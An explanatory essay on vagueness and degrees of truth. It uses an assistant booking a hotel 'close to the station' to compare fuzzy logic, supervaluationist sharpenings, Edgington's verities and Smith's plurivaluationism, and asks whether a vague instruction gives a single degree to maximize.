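# Degrees of truth and maximizing how far a vague instruction is satisfied

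## What does it mean to satisfy an instruction to degree 0.7?

Ordinary words such as "tall", "old", "quiet" and "close" are vague, meaning that they have borderline cases, to which they neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall. No amount of measuring him or thinking about the word "tall" will settle whether he is tall. Some logicians and philosophers deal with such cases by letting truth come in degrees, from 0 for clear falsehood to 1 for clear truth. If they are right, an action can also satisfy a vague instruction to some degree, such as 0.7, and an agent could try to maximize that degree. What the agent would be maximizing depends on what the number measures.

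### A hotel close to the station

Suppose a traveller tells an assistant to "book a quiet hotel close to the station". Both adjectives are vague, but "close" is easier to put numbers on. A hotel 100 metres from the station is close, and one five kilometres away is not. At 800 metres the assistant may be unsure, perhaps only because it has no map. But it may also know the exact distance, the walking time and the weight of the luggage, and still be unable to say whether the hotel is close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an absolute borderline case, which no possible method of inquiry could settle.

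Specifying the context reduces vagueness but doesn't eliminate it. What counts as "close" depends on whether a guest is walking or driving, but "close for a guest on foot" still has borderline cases. Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. "Bank" has two meanings, and a speaker can say which one she meant. "Within 800 metres" was never one of the meanings of "close", so a speaker who defines it that way is making a new rule.

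The assistant could adopt a new rule that a hotel satisfies the instruction if and only if it is within 800 metres. Such a rule can be useful, but it discards a lot of information about distance. It treats hotels at 799 and 801 metres differently, though no guest could feel the difference. It also ranks the hotel at 801 metres level with one five kilometres away, and the hotel at 799 level with one across the street. If the only free rooms in town are at 900 metres and at four kilometres, the rule gives the assistant no reason to prefer the nearer one, though any traveller would expect it to.

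Vague words also raise a logical difficulty, the sorites paradox (from the Greek word for a heap). A hotel 100 metres away is close. If a hotel *n* metres away is close, then so is a hotel *n* + 1 metres away, since one metre cannot matter. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a hotel fifty kilometres away is close. The obvious response is to reject the second premise, but in classical logic, where every statement is either true or false, this implies that for some exact number *n*, a hotel *n* metres away is close and a hotel one metre further is not. Most people find it hard to believe that a word like "close" has such an exact cutoff.

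### Degrees of truth and membership functions

A theory of degrees replaces the two values true and false with a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* (2016) describes the standard version, in which the truth values are all the real numbers from 0 (totally false) to 1 (totally true). The theory is truth-functional, meaning that the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts.

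Getting from a distance to a degree takes a membership function, a rule that turns some measurable feature into a degree to which the word applies. The measurable feature itself, here metres, is the underlying measure. For "close", take this function, with *d* for the distance in metres:

- up to 300 metres, the degree is 1;
- between 300 and 1,300 metres, the degree is (1,300 − *d*) / 1,000;
- from 1,300 metres on, the degree is 0.

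A hotel at 600 metres then counts as close to degree (1,300 − 600) / 1,000 = 0.7. At 800 metres the degree is 0.5, and at 1,200 metres it is 0.1. Hotels at 50 and 250 metres both get 1 because they have reached saturation, the point past which further change in the underlying measure, here distance, no longer raises the degree.

The scale also offers a solution to the sorites paradox. In 1922 the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz proposed a rule for "if" statements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jan Łukasiewicz* (2014) reproduces. "If *p*, then *q*" has degree 1 when *q* is at least as true as *p*; otherwise its degree is 1 minus the drop from *p* to *q*. In "if a hotel at 600 metres is close, then a hotel at 601 metres is close", the drop is from 0.7 to 0.699, so the whole statement is true to degree 0.999. Every step in the argument is true or very nearly true, which would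 explain why each one is so hard to reject, but over a thousand steps the small drops add up to the difference between clear truth and clear falsehood.

The figures 300 and 1,300 are stipulations. Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley electrical engineer who introduced fuzzy sets, acknowledged that the figures in his own examples were too. A fuzzy set is a class to which things can belong to a degree, and its membership function gives each thing's degree. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) took the class of numbers "much greater than 1" and assigned 0.01 to the number 5, 0.2 to 10, 0.95 to 100 and 1 to 500. He described such an assignment as "precise, albeit subjective". He also gave 0.7 to the claim that 100 is much greater than 10, without arguing for 0.7 over 0.6.

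The same is true of the hotel function. It gets the clear cases right and never makes a nearer hotel less close than a farther one, but many other curves do that too, and some would give the hotel at 600 metres a degree of 0.8 or 0.55. The function also has exact corners at 300 and 1,300 metres, whereas speakers are as unsure about where the borderline zone begins as about the cases inside it (philosophers call this higher-order vagueness). So 0.7 is the hotel's degree under this function, but it is much harder to defend the claim that the English word "close" applies to the hotel to that degree.

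### From truth to satisfaction

An instruction such as "book a hotel" has conditions of satisfaction rather than being true or false. *Speech Act*, an introductory text on the philosophy of language, presents this notion as a generalization of truth, on which an assertion succeeds when it captures how things are and an imperative succeeds when the world conforms to it. Intentions have conditions of satisfaction too. Mikhail Kissine, setting out John Searle's view, distinguishes beliefs from desires and intentions by where the fault lies when they fail. The fault is in the mind when a belief doesn't fit the world, and in the world when it doesn't fit a desire or intention. Desires differ from intentions because a desire can be satisfied no matter what brings about the thing desired. A traveller's desire for a room is satisfied even if a friend reserves it, while an assistant's intention to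 book a room is satisfied only if the assistant books it.

An action or outcome satisfies an instruction or intention to the degree that it is true that it does what was asked. In this example, the statement whose truth matters is "the assistant has booked a hotel close to the station". If the assistant books a room 600 metres away, there is clearly a booking, the building is clearly a hotel, and "close" applies to degree 0.7, so the booking satisfies this part of the instruction to degree 0.7. The traveller also asked for quiet, which would need its own membership function, perhaps over decibels, and the two degrees would then need a rule to combine them into one.

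This extends the ordinary notion of satisfaction, and someone could reject the extension. According to *Speech Act*, an imperative is satisfied "just in case it is fulfilled", which most naturally means all or nothing. Someone could accept that "this hotel is close" is true to degree 0.7 and still hold that people who give instructions have a threshold in mind, so any hotel that is close enough satisfies the instruction completely. That view is consistent with the logic of degrees.

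The definition mentions both instructions and intentions because an action can satisfy them to different degrees. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes an AI system that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends, and cites King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, as the standard warning about the first. Suppose a hotel is 250 metres from the station platforms but across the tracks, and the walk around to its entrance takes twenty minutes. Measured in a straight line, booking it satisfies the words of the instruction to a degree close to 1, but it satisfies the intention to a much lower degree, because the traveller had a short walk in mind. A degree of 0.7 is therefore not much use unless we know which of the two it describes.

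### Other things that 0.7 could mean

Numbers between 0 and 1 turn up everywhere, and several of them are easy to mistake for a degree of satisfaction.

A degree of satisfaction is most likely to be confused with a probability. Suppose the assistant books a hotel that has a 70% chance of being next door to the station and is otherwise out at the airport. Checking a map would settle whether that hotel is close, whereas the hotel at 600 metres would still be close to degree 0.7 however much the assistant found out. Zadeh had this difference in mind when he called the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature". An agent can face both kinds of number at once, and can then average the possible degrees, weighted by their probabilities, to get an expected degree.

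A degree of satisfaction also differs from a progress count. If the traveller ordered ten bookings and the assistant has made seven, 70% of the subtasks are done, but each booking is either made or not made, and "all ten are made" is completely false. The hotel at 600 metres has no unfinished part for the assistant to complete.

A degree of 0.7 also need not mean that 70% of people accept the statement. Guests might all consider a hotel a borderline case of "close", yet split in any proportion when forced to answer yes or no. Some logicians do define degrees of truth by votes. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls voting semantics, a statement's truth value is the share of people who accept it. Without further restrictions, this produces probabilities rather than a truth-functional logic. To get the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not", one has to assume that each voter has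 a fixed level of scepticism and judges complex statements consistently with it.

Typicality also comes in degrees, but it is different from degree of truth. A capsule hotel, which has sleeping pods instead of rooms, is a very atypical hotel but still clearly a hotel, so "this is a hotel" can be true of it to degree 1.

Finally, satisfying an instruction to degree 0.7 need not provide 70% of the value of satisfying it fully. A traveller who only wants a bed may get everything she needs from the hotel 600 metres from the station. If she cancels her train and hires a car, the hotel is still as near the station as before, but its nearness may be worth nothing to her.

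### Where the idea came from

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who defined "vague" for a philosophical dictionary in 1902, was early to connect vagueness with doubts about two-valued logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* notes that he questioned whether every statement is true or false, for reasons related to borderline cases, and sketched three-valued tables that were published only much later.

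Łukasiewicz published the first explicit system for a different reason, to defend free will. If a prediction of someone's action is already true today, he argued, then the action must happen, so he gave such predictions a third value, "possible", written ½. He published this three-valued system in 1920 and showed two years later how to allow infinitely many values between 0 and 1. He read these as degrees of possibility and compared them to probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had already used fractions as truth values before the First World War, in a book on probability. For an urn with *m* black balls and *n* white ones, he gave "*x* is a black ball in this urn" the value *m*/(*m* + *n*). The mathematics that theorists of vagueness later adopted therefore began with questions about chance and the future, which may be part of why people still confuse degrees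 of truth with probabilities.

The philosopher Max Black began *Vagueness* (1937) with the gap between the ideal objects of science and the things people actually meet. A draughtsman's line, for example, looks like a corrugated trench under a microscope. He proposed a "consistency profile", a curve that records how consistently speakers apply a word along a series of cases. Filippone, La Rosa and Tabacchi, in *Max Black and a Logic of Vagueness*, credit this curve with inspiring Zadeh's fuzzy sets. Zadeh sent Black his early papers, and Black wrote back in 1967 with encouragement and suggested that Zadeh read an article Black had published in 1963. In that article, Black attacked many-valued logic as a treatment of vagueness because he thought adding middle values only multiplies the lines that someone has to draw.

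Zadeh wrote mostly about classes, and mentioned in a footnote that one could read his grades of membership as truth values. Goguen (1969) took up the logic in *The logic of inexact concepts*, where he modelled the word "short" with a fuzzy set and argued that the sorites paradox then disappears. He also used the shape of the membership function to distinguish generality, ambiguity and vagueness, which people confuse. A word is general when its membership function is high over a range of cases, ambiguous when the function has more than one peak, and vague when it takes values other than 0 and 1. With the hotel function above, "close" is general and vague but not ambiguous. The term "fuzzy logic" came later, and Filippone and colleagues attribute it to the linguist George Lakoff.

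Many philosophers of vagueness do without degrees of truth. Epistemicists keep classical logic and hold that "close" has an exact cut-off that nobody can know. Supervaluationists hold that a borderline statement has no truth value, and they count a compound statement as true when it is true on every admissible way of making its vague words precise. Contextualists explain the sorites paradox by saying that what a vague word applies to shifts as the conversation moves from one case to the next.

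## Which theories of vagueness use degrees, and do their degrees follow the same rules?

Philosophers who accept degrees don't all mean the same thing by them. In fuzzy logic, a degree is a truth value. David Lewis in 1970 and Hans Kamp in 1975 proposed measuring how many of the ways of making a vague word precise would make a statement true. Dorothy Edgington's degrees measure how close a statement comes to being clearly true. All of these theories can give a hotel 600 metres from the station a degree of 0.7 for "close", but the degrees differ when a traveller asks for a hotel that is close and quiet.

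### Fuzzy logic and its rules for "and"

Fuzzy logic is truth-functional, so the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts and how they are combined, not on what the parts mean or whether they are related. The simplest case is "not", which turns a degree of *a* into 1 − *a*. If "the hotel is close" has degree 0.7, then "the hotel is not close" has degree 0.3.

"And" has several candidate rules. Suppose the hotel 600 metres away is also quiet to degree 0.5. The three standard rules give these degrees to "the hotel is close and quiet":

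- the minimum, which is the smaller of *a* and *b*, gives 0.5;
- the product, *a* × *b*, gives 0.35;
- the Łukasiewicz rule, which is the larger of 0 and *a* + *b* − 1, gives 0.2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Goguen with the original rules, under which an "and" sentence takes the minimum of its parts' degrees of truth, an "or" sentence takes the maximum, and the negation of a sentence true to degree *a* is true to degree 1 − *a*. Kenton Machina, who defended degrees of truth in 1976, went further and let arguments be valid to a degree.

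The minimum seems natural because it makes a hotel only as good as its worse feature. Logicians wanted other rules because a partly true premise may weaken an argument more the more often the argument relies on it. In the sorites argument about hotels, each of the thousand steps between 300 and 1,300 metres has degree 0.999. Joining all thousand with the minimum still gives 0.999, the same as a single step. The product gives about 0.37. With the Łukasiewicz rule, each step subtracts 0.001, so the result is 0, which matches the fall from clearly close at 300 metres to clearly not close at 1,300.

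The logician Petr Hájek, whose 1998 monograph made fuzzy logic a branch of mathematical logic, studied all of these rules as members of one class, the t-norms (short for "triangular norms"). As Hájek (2005) defines t-norms, the order and grouping of the parts must not affect the degree of the whole. Raising the degree of one part must never lower the degree of the whole. Joining a statement to a completely true one must leave its degree unchanged, so *a* combined with 1 is *a*.

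These conditions imply that a compound is never truer than its weakest part, because combining *a* with *b* can't give more than combining *a* with 1, which gives *a*. The minimum therefore gives the highest degrees of any t-norm. It is also the only t-norm on which repetition never lowers the degree of truth, so that "quiet and quiet" is always as true as "quiet". (If combining *a* with itself gives *a*, then combining *a* with a larger *b* must give at least *a*, and it can't give more, so it gives *a*.) There are infinitely many other t-norms, but every continuous one consists, roughly speaking, of copies of the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz rule.

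The rules for "and" don't all fit the rule for "not", 1 − *a*. Hájek's approach derives the other connectives from "and", and treats "not *p*" as "if *p*, then something totally false". This gives 1 − *a* with the Łukasiewicz rule, but with the minimum or the product, the negation of anything true to a degree above 0 gets degree 0. "The hotel is not close" would then be completely false of a hotel 1,299 metres away, even though "the hotel is close" is true of it only to degree 0.001. Logicians who want to use 1 − *a* with the minimum or the product have to add it as a separate rule, and they commonly do.

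### Fine's objection

A truth-functional rule ignores any logical link between the statements it combines. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, argued that this makes such rules wrong for vague language. In his example, a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both borderline, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is borderline, like its parts, rather than false.

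If "pink", "red" and "small" each have a degree of 0.5, a truth-functional rule must give "pink and red" the same degree as "pink and small", because it calculates both from 0.5 and 0.5, even though the correct degrees are different.

Fine calls such logical links between borderline statements penumbral connections. Some hold within a single word. For example, if one man counts as bald, so does a man with fewer hairs. Others hold between words, as with "pink" and "red". The plainest case is a statement and its own negation. If "the room is quiet" has degree 0.5, then "the room is not quiet" also has degree 0.5. "The room is quiet and not quiet" then gets 0.5 by the minimum, 0.25 by the product and 0 by the Łukasiewicz rule. Fine takes it as obvious that this statement is false. If he's right, the minimum and the product are both wrong, at least when used with 1 − *a* for "not".

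The Łukasiewicz rule passes this test for every degree, because *a* + (1 − *a*) − 1 is always 0. Fine argued against theories on which joining two borderline statements with "and" always makes a borderline statement, and the Łukasiewicz rule doesn't imply that. But the rule gets "pink and red" right only by also giving 0 to "pink and small", and it even gives 0 to "the room is quiet and quiet".

"Or" and "all" raise the same problem. Fuzzy logic gives an "or" statement the higher of its two parts' degrees, so "the blob is pink or red" gets only 0.5, though the blob has to be one colour or the other. An "all" statement gets the lowest degree of any of its instances. Fine imagines several pretenders to a throne, each a borderline case of "rightful monarch". If each is the rightful monarch to degree 0.5, then "all the pretenders are the rightful monarch" also has degree 0.5, though at most one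 of them can be.

### Counting sharpenings

Fine's own theory is a version of supervaluationism that uses sharpenings, the admissible ways of making a vague word precise. A sharpening of "close" sets an exact cutoff, perhaps 700 metres or 1,100, without changing the clear cases. On any one sharpening, every statement is true or false and classical logic applies. A statement that is true on all sharpenings is simply true, or in Fine's words, "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". "The blob is pink and red" is false on all of them, because on any sharpening where the blob is pink, it is not red.

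This theory has no degrees. Hotels at 400 and 1,200 metres have the same status, since "close" applies to each on some sharpenings and not on others. Lewis and Kamp saw that the same machinery could supply degrees if one measured the share of sharpenings on which a statement is true. Suppose the admissible cutoffs for "close" run from 300 to 1,300 metres and all have equal weight. A hotel at 600 metres is close on every cutoff from 600 metres up. Those cutoffs cover 700 of the 1,000 metres, so the hotel is close to degree 0.7, the same degree that the stipulated membership function gives. If cutoffs near 500 metres had more weight than those near 1,200, the curve relating degree to distance would have a different shape.

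Admissible sharpenings must respect the order of the cases, so none counts a farther hotel as close and a nearer one as not close. *Measuring Graded Membership* (Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an example from Kamp's later work with the linguist Barbara Partee. Alma and Bob are both borderline adults, but Bob is more adult than Alma. If 60% of the sharpenings count Alma as an adult and 80% count Bob, their degrees are 0.6 and 0.8. Every sharpening that includes Alma also includes Bob, so "Alma is an adult and Bob is not" has degree 0, and "Bob is an adult and Alma is not" has degree 0.2. Taking the minimum of the two parts' degrees would instead give these statements 0.2 and 0.4.

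Lewis and Kamp were mainly trying to explain comparatives such as "closer". *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* analyses one hotel as closer than another if some way of drawing the line counts only the first as close. Kamp had a reason not to replace this with a comparison of degrees. Kennedy (2006), in the seminar handout *Partial Models, Supervaluation and Degrees of Truth*, reports Kamp's example of two people, one much better at solving mathematical problems and the other more quick-witted. A measure over sharpenings, which are reasonable ways of making "clever" precise, may well give one of them a higher degree of cleverness. But some sharpenings favour the other, so it isn't obvious that either is cleverer. Kamp preferred to say that one person is cleverer than another only if every sharpening that counts the other as clever also counts her as clever, and some sharpenings count only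 her.

Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, work out the idea of a share in full. They give each sharpening a weight for how admissible it is in a given context, with the weights adding up to 1. (Most earlier writers treated admissibility as a yes-or-no matter.) A statement's degree is the total weight of the sharpenings on which it is true. From this definition, they prove that the degrees obey the laws of probability. Logical truths have degree 1 and contradictions have degree 0. "Not" is still 1 − *a*, and "or" follows the familiar formula

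degree(*A* or *B*) = degree(*A*) + degree(*B*) − degree(*A* and *B*).

No formula gives the degree of "*A* and *B*" from the degrees of *A* and *B* alone, so the theory isn't truth-functional. An example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson shows the difference. A man is drifting off to sleep, and at some moment he is awake to degree 0.5 and asleep to degree 0.5. If "and" takes the minimum of the two degrees and "or" takes the maximum, "he is awake and he is asleep" and "he is awake or he is asleep" both get 0.5. In this theory, if every admissible sharpening makes him exactly one of the two, the "and" sentence gets 0 and the "or" sentence gets 1.

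Suppose a room is quiet to degree 0.5 and its hotel is close to degree 0.5. These degrees are the same in every row below, so any given truth-functional rule produces the same result in every row.

| Statement | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Share of sharpenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet and quiet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| quiet and not quiet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| quiet and close | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | between 0 and 0.5 |

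Williamson had also objected to degrees from sharpenings. If "David is braver than Saul" means that "David is brave" is truer than "Saul is brave", then "Saul is brave" can't be completely true, and no one can truly say that Saul is brave but David is braver. Similarly, a 30° angle is more acute than a 60° angle, though both are acute. Iacona and Iaquinto reply that a higher degree of bravery may imply being braver, but being braver doesn't imply a higher degree. This seems right, and it is what we should expect if degrees saturate. Hotels 50 and 250 metres away both satisfy "close" to degree 1, though the first is closer.

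They also interpret the same mathematics without degrees of truth. The weights could measure how reasonable it is to believe that a sharpening fits the meaning of the word, and their total would be the statement's credibility. An epistemicist, who thinks "close" has an exact but unknowable cutoff, could accept a credibility of 0.7 for "the hotel is close" and still hold that the statement is either true or false. We therefore can't conclude that truth comes in degrees just because the number assigned to a statement behaves like a probability.

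### Edgington's verities

Edgington also holds that degrees obey the rules of probability, but she doesn't start from sharpenings. She calls her degrees verities. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains that the key notion is conditional verity, the value that *B* would have if one decided to count *A* as definitely true. The rule for "and" is

verity(*A* and *B*) = verity(*A*) × verity(*B*, given *A*).

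Keefe gives the example of two borderline tall men, Tim and Tek, of whom Tim is slightly taller. Anyone who decides to count Tek as tall has to count Tim as tall too, so "Tim is tall" given "Tek is tall" has verity 1. "Both are tall" then has the same verity as "Tek is tall", and "Tek is tall and Tim is not" has verity 0. Counting Tim as tall doesn't quite settle whether Tek is tall, but it puts Tek near the top of the remaining borderline cases, so "Tek is tall" given "Tim is tall" has a verity close to 1.

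The room is quiet to degree 0.5. "Not quiet" given "quiet" has verity 0, so "quiet and not quiet" gets 0.5 × 0 = 0. "Quiet" given "quiet" has verity 1, so "quiet and quiet" gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If counting a hotel as close doesn't affect whether it is quiet, the rule simply multiplies the two degrees, so the hotel at 600 metres gets 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

Edgington compares the sorites paradox with the paradox of the preface, in which a careful author believes every sentence in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. Small doubts about each sentence add up to a large doubt about the whole book. Similarly, each step of the sorites falls slightly short of clear truth. The conclusion of a valid argument can fall short by no more than the sum of its premises' shortfalls, but with a thousand premises that sum can be large enough for the conclusion to be clearly false.

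Keefe points out that this doesn't explain the short version of the paradox, which replaces the thousand steps with one general premise, "if a hotel is close, so is any hotel one metre farther away". In Edgington's theory, this premise has verity 0. It also gets 0 if degrees are measured by sharpenings, since each sharpening has a last close hotel. Yet people find the general premise about as hard to deny as any single step. Edgington treats the long version as basic, but Keefe finds it more plausible that people accept the single steps because they already believe that such a small difference can't matter. Fuzzy logic handles the short version better, because it gives the general premise the degree of its lowest instance, 0.999, which makes the premise nearly true.

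Keefe also doubts that verities can guide reasoning. People can roughly gauge the verity of "this hotel is close" by how inclined they are to call it close. For compound statements, that inclination can be badly wrong, as it is with the general premise. People would therefore have to calculate a compound statement's verity, which requires knowing the verities of its parts and how they are linked.

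Philosophers disagree about whether verities are degrees of truth. Edgington avoids calling them that, and suggests that verities and ordinary truth and falsehood are two compatible descriptions of the same thing. *Verities and truth-values* argues against this, saying that classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles connecting the two descriptions. Keefe asks why the sorites should end in a false conclusion if what decreases along the series isn't truth.

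Edgington also left open where verities come from and why they should behave like probabilities. Decock and Douven, in *What is Graded Membership?*, complained more generally that nobody had satisfactorily explained what graded membership is or described in detail how to determine it. Their answer uses conceptual spaces, which represent things as points that are farther apart the more the things differ. Colours, for instance, form a space with dimensions for hue, brightness and saturation. Red has a region of equally typical shades rather than a single one, and so does pink. If we choose one typical shade for each colour and assign every other shade to the nearest of these, the space divides into exact colour regions. Different choices put the borders in slightly different places.

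Each such division works as a sharpening, and a shade is red to the extent that the divisions place it among the reds. Decock and Douven (2017) use this construction to explain why verities would have the structure of probabilities. The geometry of the space is also supposed to supply a principled way to choose a measure over sharpenings, which Kamp and Partee had acknowledged they lacked. Douven and colleagues note that researchers widely accept conceptual spaces for perceptual concepts such as colour, but that it is an open question how many other concepts these spaces suit.

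### Smith's theory and his reply to Fine

Nicholas J. J. Smith defends truth-functional degrees but denies that a vague word has a single correct set of them. His theory rests on a definition of vagueness, as Fermüller (2010) explains in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, a review of Smith's 2008 book of the same name. A word is vague, roughly, if statements applying it to two very similar things are always very similar in respect of truth. The things must be similar in the respects relevant to the word, so for "close" two hotels at 799 and 801 metres are very similar. With only two truth values, "close" would have to switch suddenly from true to false at some distance. Smith calls this the jolt problem, and degrees avoid it because they can decrease gradually. A stronger principle, that "close" must be exactly as true of the hotel at 801 metres as of the one at 799, would lead back to the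 sorites paradox. Smith thinks the paradox is compelling because people often act as if they believed this stronger principle.

Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth* that three values are enough to avoid jolts. If the middle value means "both true and false", then "close" is true of both a clearly close hotel and a borderline one, so the two still have something in common. Smith had already rejected three-valued theories, arguing that truth and falsehood are too far apart for any third value to be very close to both. Either way, three values are too few for ranking borderline cases, because borderline hotels at 400 and 1,200 metres would get the same value.

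Smith also responds to the objection that degrees are artificially precise, since it's hard to believe that anyone could be nice to degree exactly 0.873. He replies that many assignments of degrees fit how people use a word like "close", and no single one is correct. These assignments may give the hotel at 600 metres 0.7, 0.8 or 0.55. Smith calls this view fuzzy plurivaluationism. It resembles counting sharpenings, but a sharpening makes "close" completely true or completely false of each hotel, so intermediate degrees appear only when someone adds up the sharpenings. Each of Smith's acceptable assignments already contains intermediate degrees, and he doesn't average the assignments into one.

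Within each assignment, according to Cobreros and colleagues, Smith uses the minimum, the maximum and 1 − *a*. So "the room is quiet and not quiet" gets 0.5 when "quiet" has degree 0.5. Smith handles this by changing the definition of validity, so that an argument is valid if its conclusion has a degree of at least 0.5 whenever all its premises are above 0.5. A contradiction can never rise above 0.5, because *a* and 1 − *a* can't both do so, and this definition recovers all the valid arguments of classical logic. Fermüller sees rather serious drawbacks in this definition. Valid arguments no longer simply preserve one fixed standard of truth, and the match with classical logic fails if one adds Łukasiewicz's rule for "if".

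Smith has also replied to Fine's objection. He observes that philosophers have repeated it for decades with little support beyond their own intuition that "quiet and not quiet" must be completely false, and that other people's intuitions differ (some experimental subjects accept such statements). He adds that what people say about these compounds may not come from their knowledge of the language. A speaker can be fully competent with "quiet", "and" and "not" without that competence determining what to say about a borderline room. Similarly, if everyone happened to write certain sentences in green ink, the ink wouldn't have to be part of what the sentences mean. Finally, Smith points out that fuzzy logic offers much more than the minimum and the maximum. The Łukasiewicz "and" gives "quiet and not quiet" a degree of 0, and the matching "or" gives "quiet or not quiet" a degree of 1.

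The Łukasiewicz rule answers the objection about contradictions but not the one about the blob, because no single rule can treat "pink and red" differently from "pink and small". A fuzzy logician could use several rules, and Fermüller reports that mathematical fuzzy logicians do study different kinds of "and" as models of different uses of the English word. But someone would then have to decide which kind applies to which sentence. In Fine's examples, that depends on whether the parts are logically linked, which is information that truth-functional rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

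Smith's point about competence is harder to dismiss, because it challenges the evidence for the objection. It may well be true of "quiet and not quiet", but it is less convincing for "the hotel at 900 metres is close and the hotel at 600 metres is not". The two parts have degrees of 0.4 and 0.3, so the minimum rule makes the whole statement true to degree 0.3. Yet someone who thought the statement was even slightly true, with the context held fixed, would seem not to understand "close", since knowing that a nearer hotel is at least as close as a farther one looks like part of knowing the word. Smith's reply weakens Fine's objection considerably, but cases like this one still count against truth-functional rules.

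### From one condition to two

For a single vague condition, these disputes make little practical difference. Each theory can use the same curve to assign degrees to distances. Clear cases get 1, clear non-cases get 0, and the farther of two hotels never gets a higher degree than the nearer one. If "close" has degree *a*, each theory can also give "not close" a degree of 1 − *a*. Smith allows many curves instead of one, but none of them would give the farther hotel a higher degree of closeness.

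A fuzzy rule gives a single degree for two conditions together, based on their separate degrees, whereas the probabilistic theories allow a range. Let "close" have degree *a* and "quiet" degree *b*. The sharpenings on which a hotel is both close and quiet can't have more weight than those on which it is close, or than those on which it is quiet. Their weight must also be at least *a* + *b* − 1, because the two sets have to overlap by that much to fit within a total weight of 1. So the degree of "close and quiet" can be anything from the Łukasiewicz value to the minimum, which for degrees of 0.7 and 0.5 means from 0.2 to 0.5. It equals the minimum when one set of sharpenings lies inside the other, as with Alma and Bob both being adults. It equals the Łukasiewicz value when the sets overlap as little as possible, as with "quiet" and "not quiet", and the product when the two words vary independently.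 To find a hotel's degree within that range, the assistant would need to know how the standards for the two words are related, for instance whether a strict reading of "close" tends to come with a strict reading of "quiet". Choosing one fuzzy rule means assuming the same relationship for every pair of conditions.

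## Is there a single number to maximize?

An assistant told only to "book a hotel close to the station" has one vague condition to satisfy, so it doesn't need a rule for combining degrees. But choosing the hotel with the highest degree still rests on three assumptions. Any two hotels must be comparable in how well "close" applies to them. At least one hotel must have a degree that no other exceeds. And the choice shouldn't depend on arbitrary numbers, such as the 300 and 1,300 metres in the membership function above.

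An instruction to pick a close hotel from a list with known distances meets all of these conditions, though not every instruction does. Any two distances can be compared, a finite list always contains a nearest hotel, and every reasonable curve for "close" gives that hotel the highest value, perhaps tied with others that also get 1.

### An instruction with no best action

Suppose the instruction is "put the sofa as near the wall as you can without touching it". Let the degree to which it is satisfied be 1 − *d* for a gap of *d* metres, up to one metre, and 0 if the sofa touches the wall. A gap of ten centimetres gets 0.9 and a gap of one centimetre gets 0.99. Halving any gap raises the degree, but closing it drops the degree to 0. The degree can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so there is no best action.

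The problem goes away if there are only finitely many options, as for a robot that positions furniture to the nearest millimetre, or if the degree saturates. For the instruction "put the sofa near the wall without touching it", presumably every gap under a few centimetres gets degree 1, so all are equally good. For "as near as you can", the degree never saturates. An agent can still fix a margin in advance, say 0.001, and accept any action whose degree is within that margin of the limit. This is sensible, but the margin comes from the agent or its designer, not from the instruction.

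### Words with more than one dimension

Once we know whether the guest is walking, "close" depends on one measurable feature, but "quiet" depends on several. One hotel may have a steady hum of traffic all night, while another is silent except for a freight train at three in the morning. We could rank them by average decibels, but the hotel with the lower average isn't obviously the quieter one.

Piggins and Salles (2007) survey how economists and philosophers deal with comparisons like this in *Instances of Indeterminacy*. In their example, a university department is choosing between two job candidates, A and B. If A is much better at research and only slightly worse at teaching, most members would probably rank A higher. But if A is much better at research and much worse at teaching, a member may be unable to rank either above the other.

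The philosopher John Broome pictures such cases as a line of possible As, all equally good at research, whose teaching improves steadily from left to right. Those at the left end are clearly worse than B, and those at the right end are clearly better. In between there is often a zone where the comparison has no determinate answer.

The candidates in this zone aren't tied with B. If one of them were exactly as good as B, every A with better teaching would be better than B and every A with worse teaching would be worse, so the zone would contain only that candidate. The same problem arises if each candidate gets a real number that always rises with better teaching, because only one possible A can have the same number as B. A single scale of degrees therefore can't represent a wide zone of this kind.

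Some philosophers, including Ruth Chang, think the candidates in the zone are comparable with B because they are "on a par" with B, which is different from being equally good. Chang argues that if we start with an A who is clearly worse than B and improve his teaching in tiny steps, no single step could make him stop being comparable with B. Piggins and Salles reply that if "comparable with B" is vague, this is just a sorites argument. The dispute makes little difference to an agent looking for a maximum, since if two candidates are on a par, neither is the best.

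### Keefe's comparison with measurement

Rosanna Keefe, who raised the doubts about Edgington's verities described above, also made a more general case against numerical degrees in "Vagueness by numbers" (1998). She compared assigning degrees of truth with measuring physical quantities. We can lay any two rods side by side and see which is longer. We then assign numbers to record the results, and choose metres or feet for convenience.

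Keefe argues that degrees of truth lack this basis, because there isn't always a fact about which of two borderline statements is truer. Marrano (2016), in *Truth from Comparison*, illustrates the point with "Einstein is intelligent" and "Mozart is intelligent". The two men were intelligent in such different ways that it is hard to say which statement is truer, but if degrees of truth are real numbers, either one statement is truer or both are equally true.

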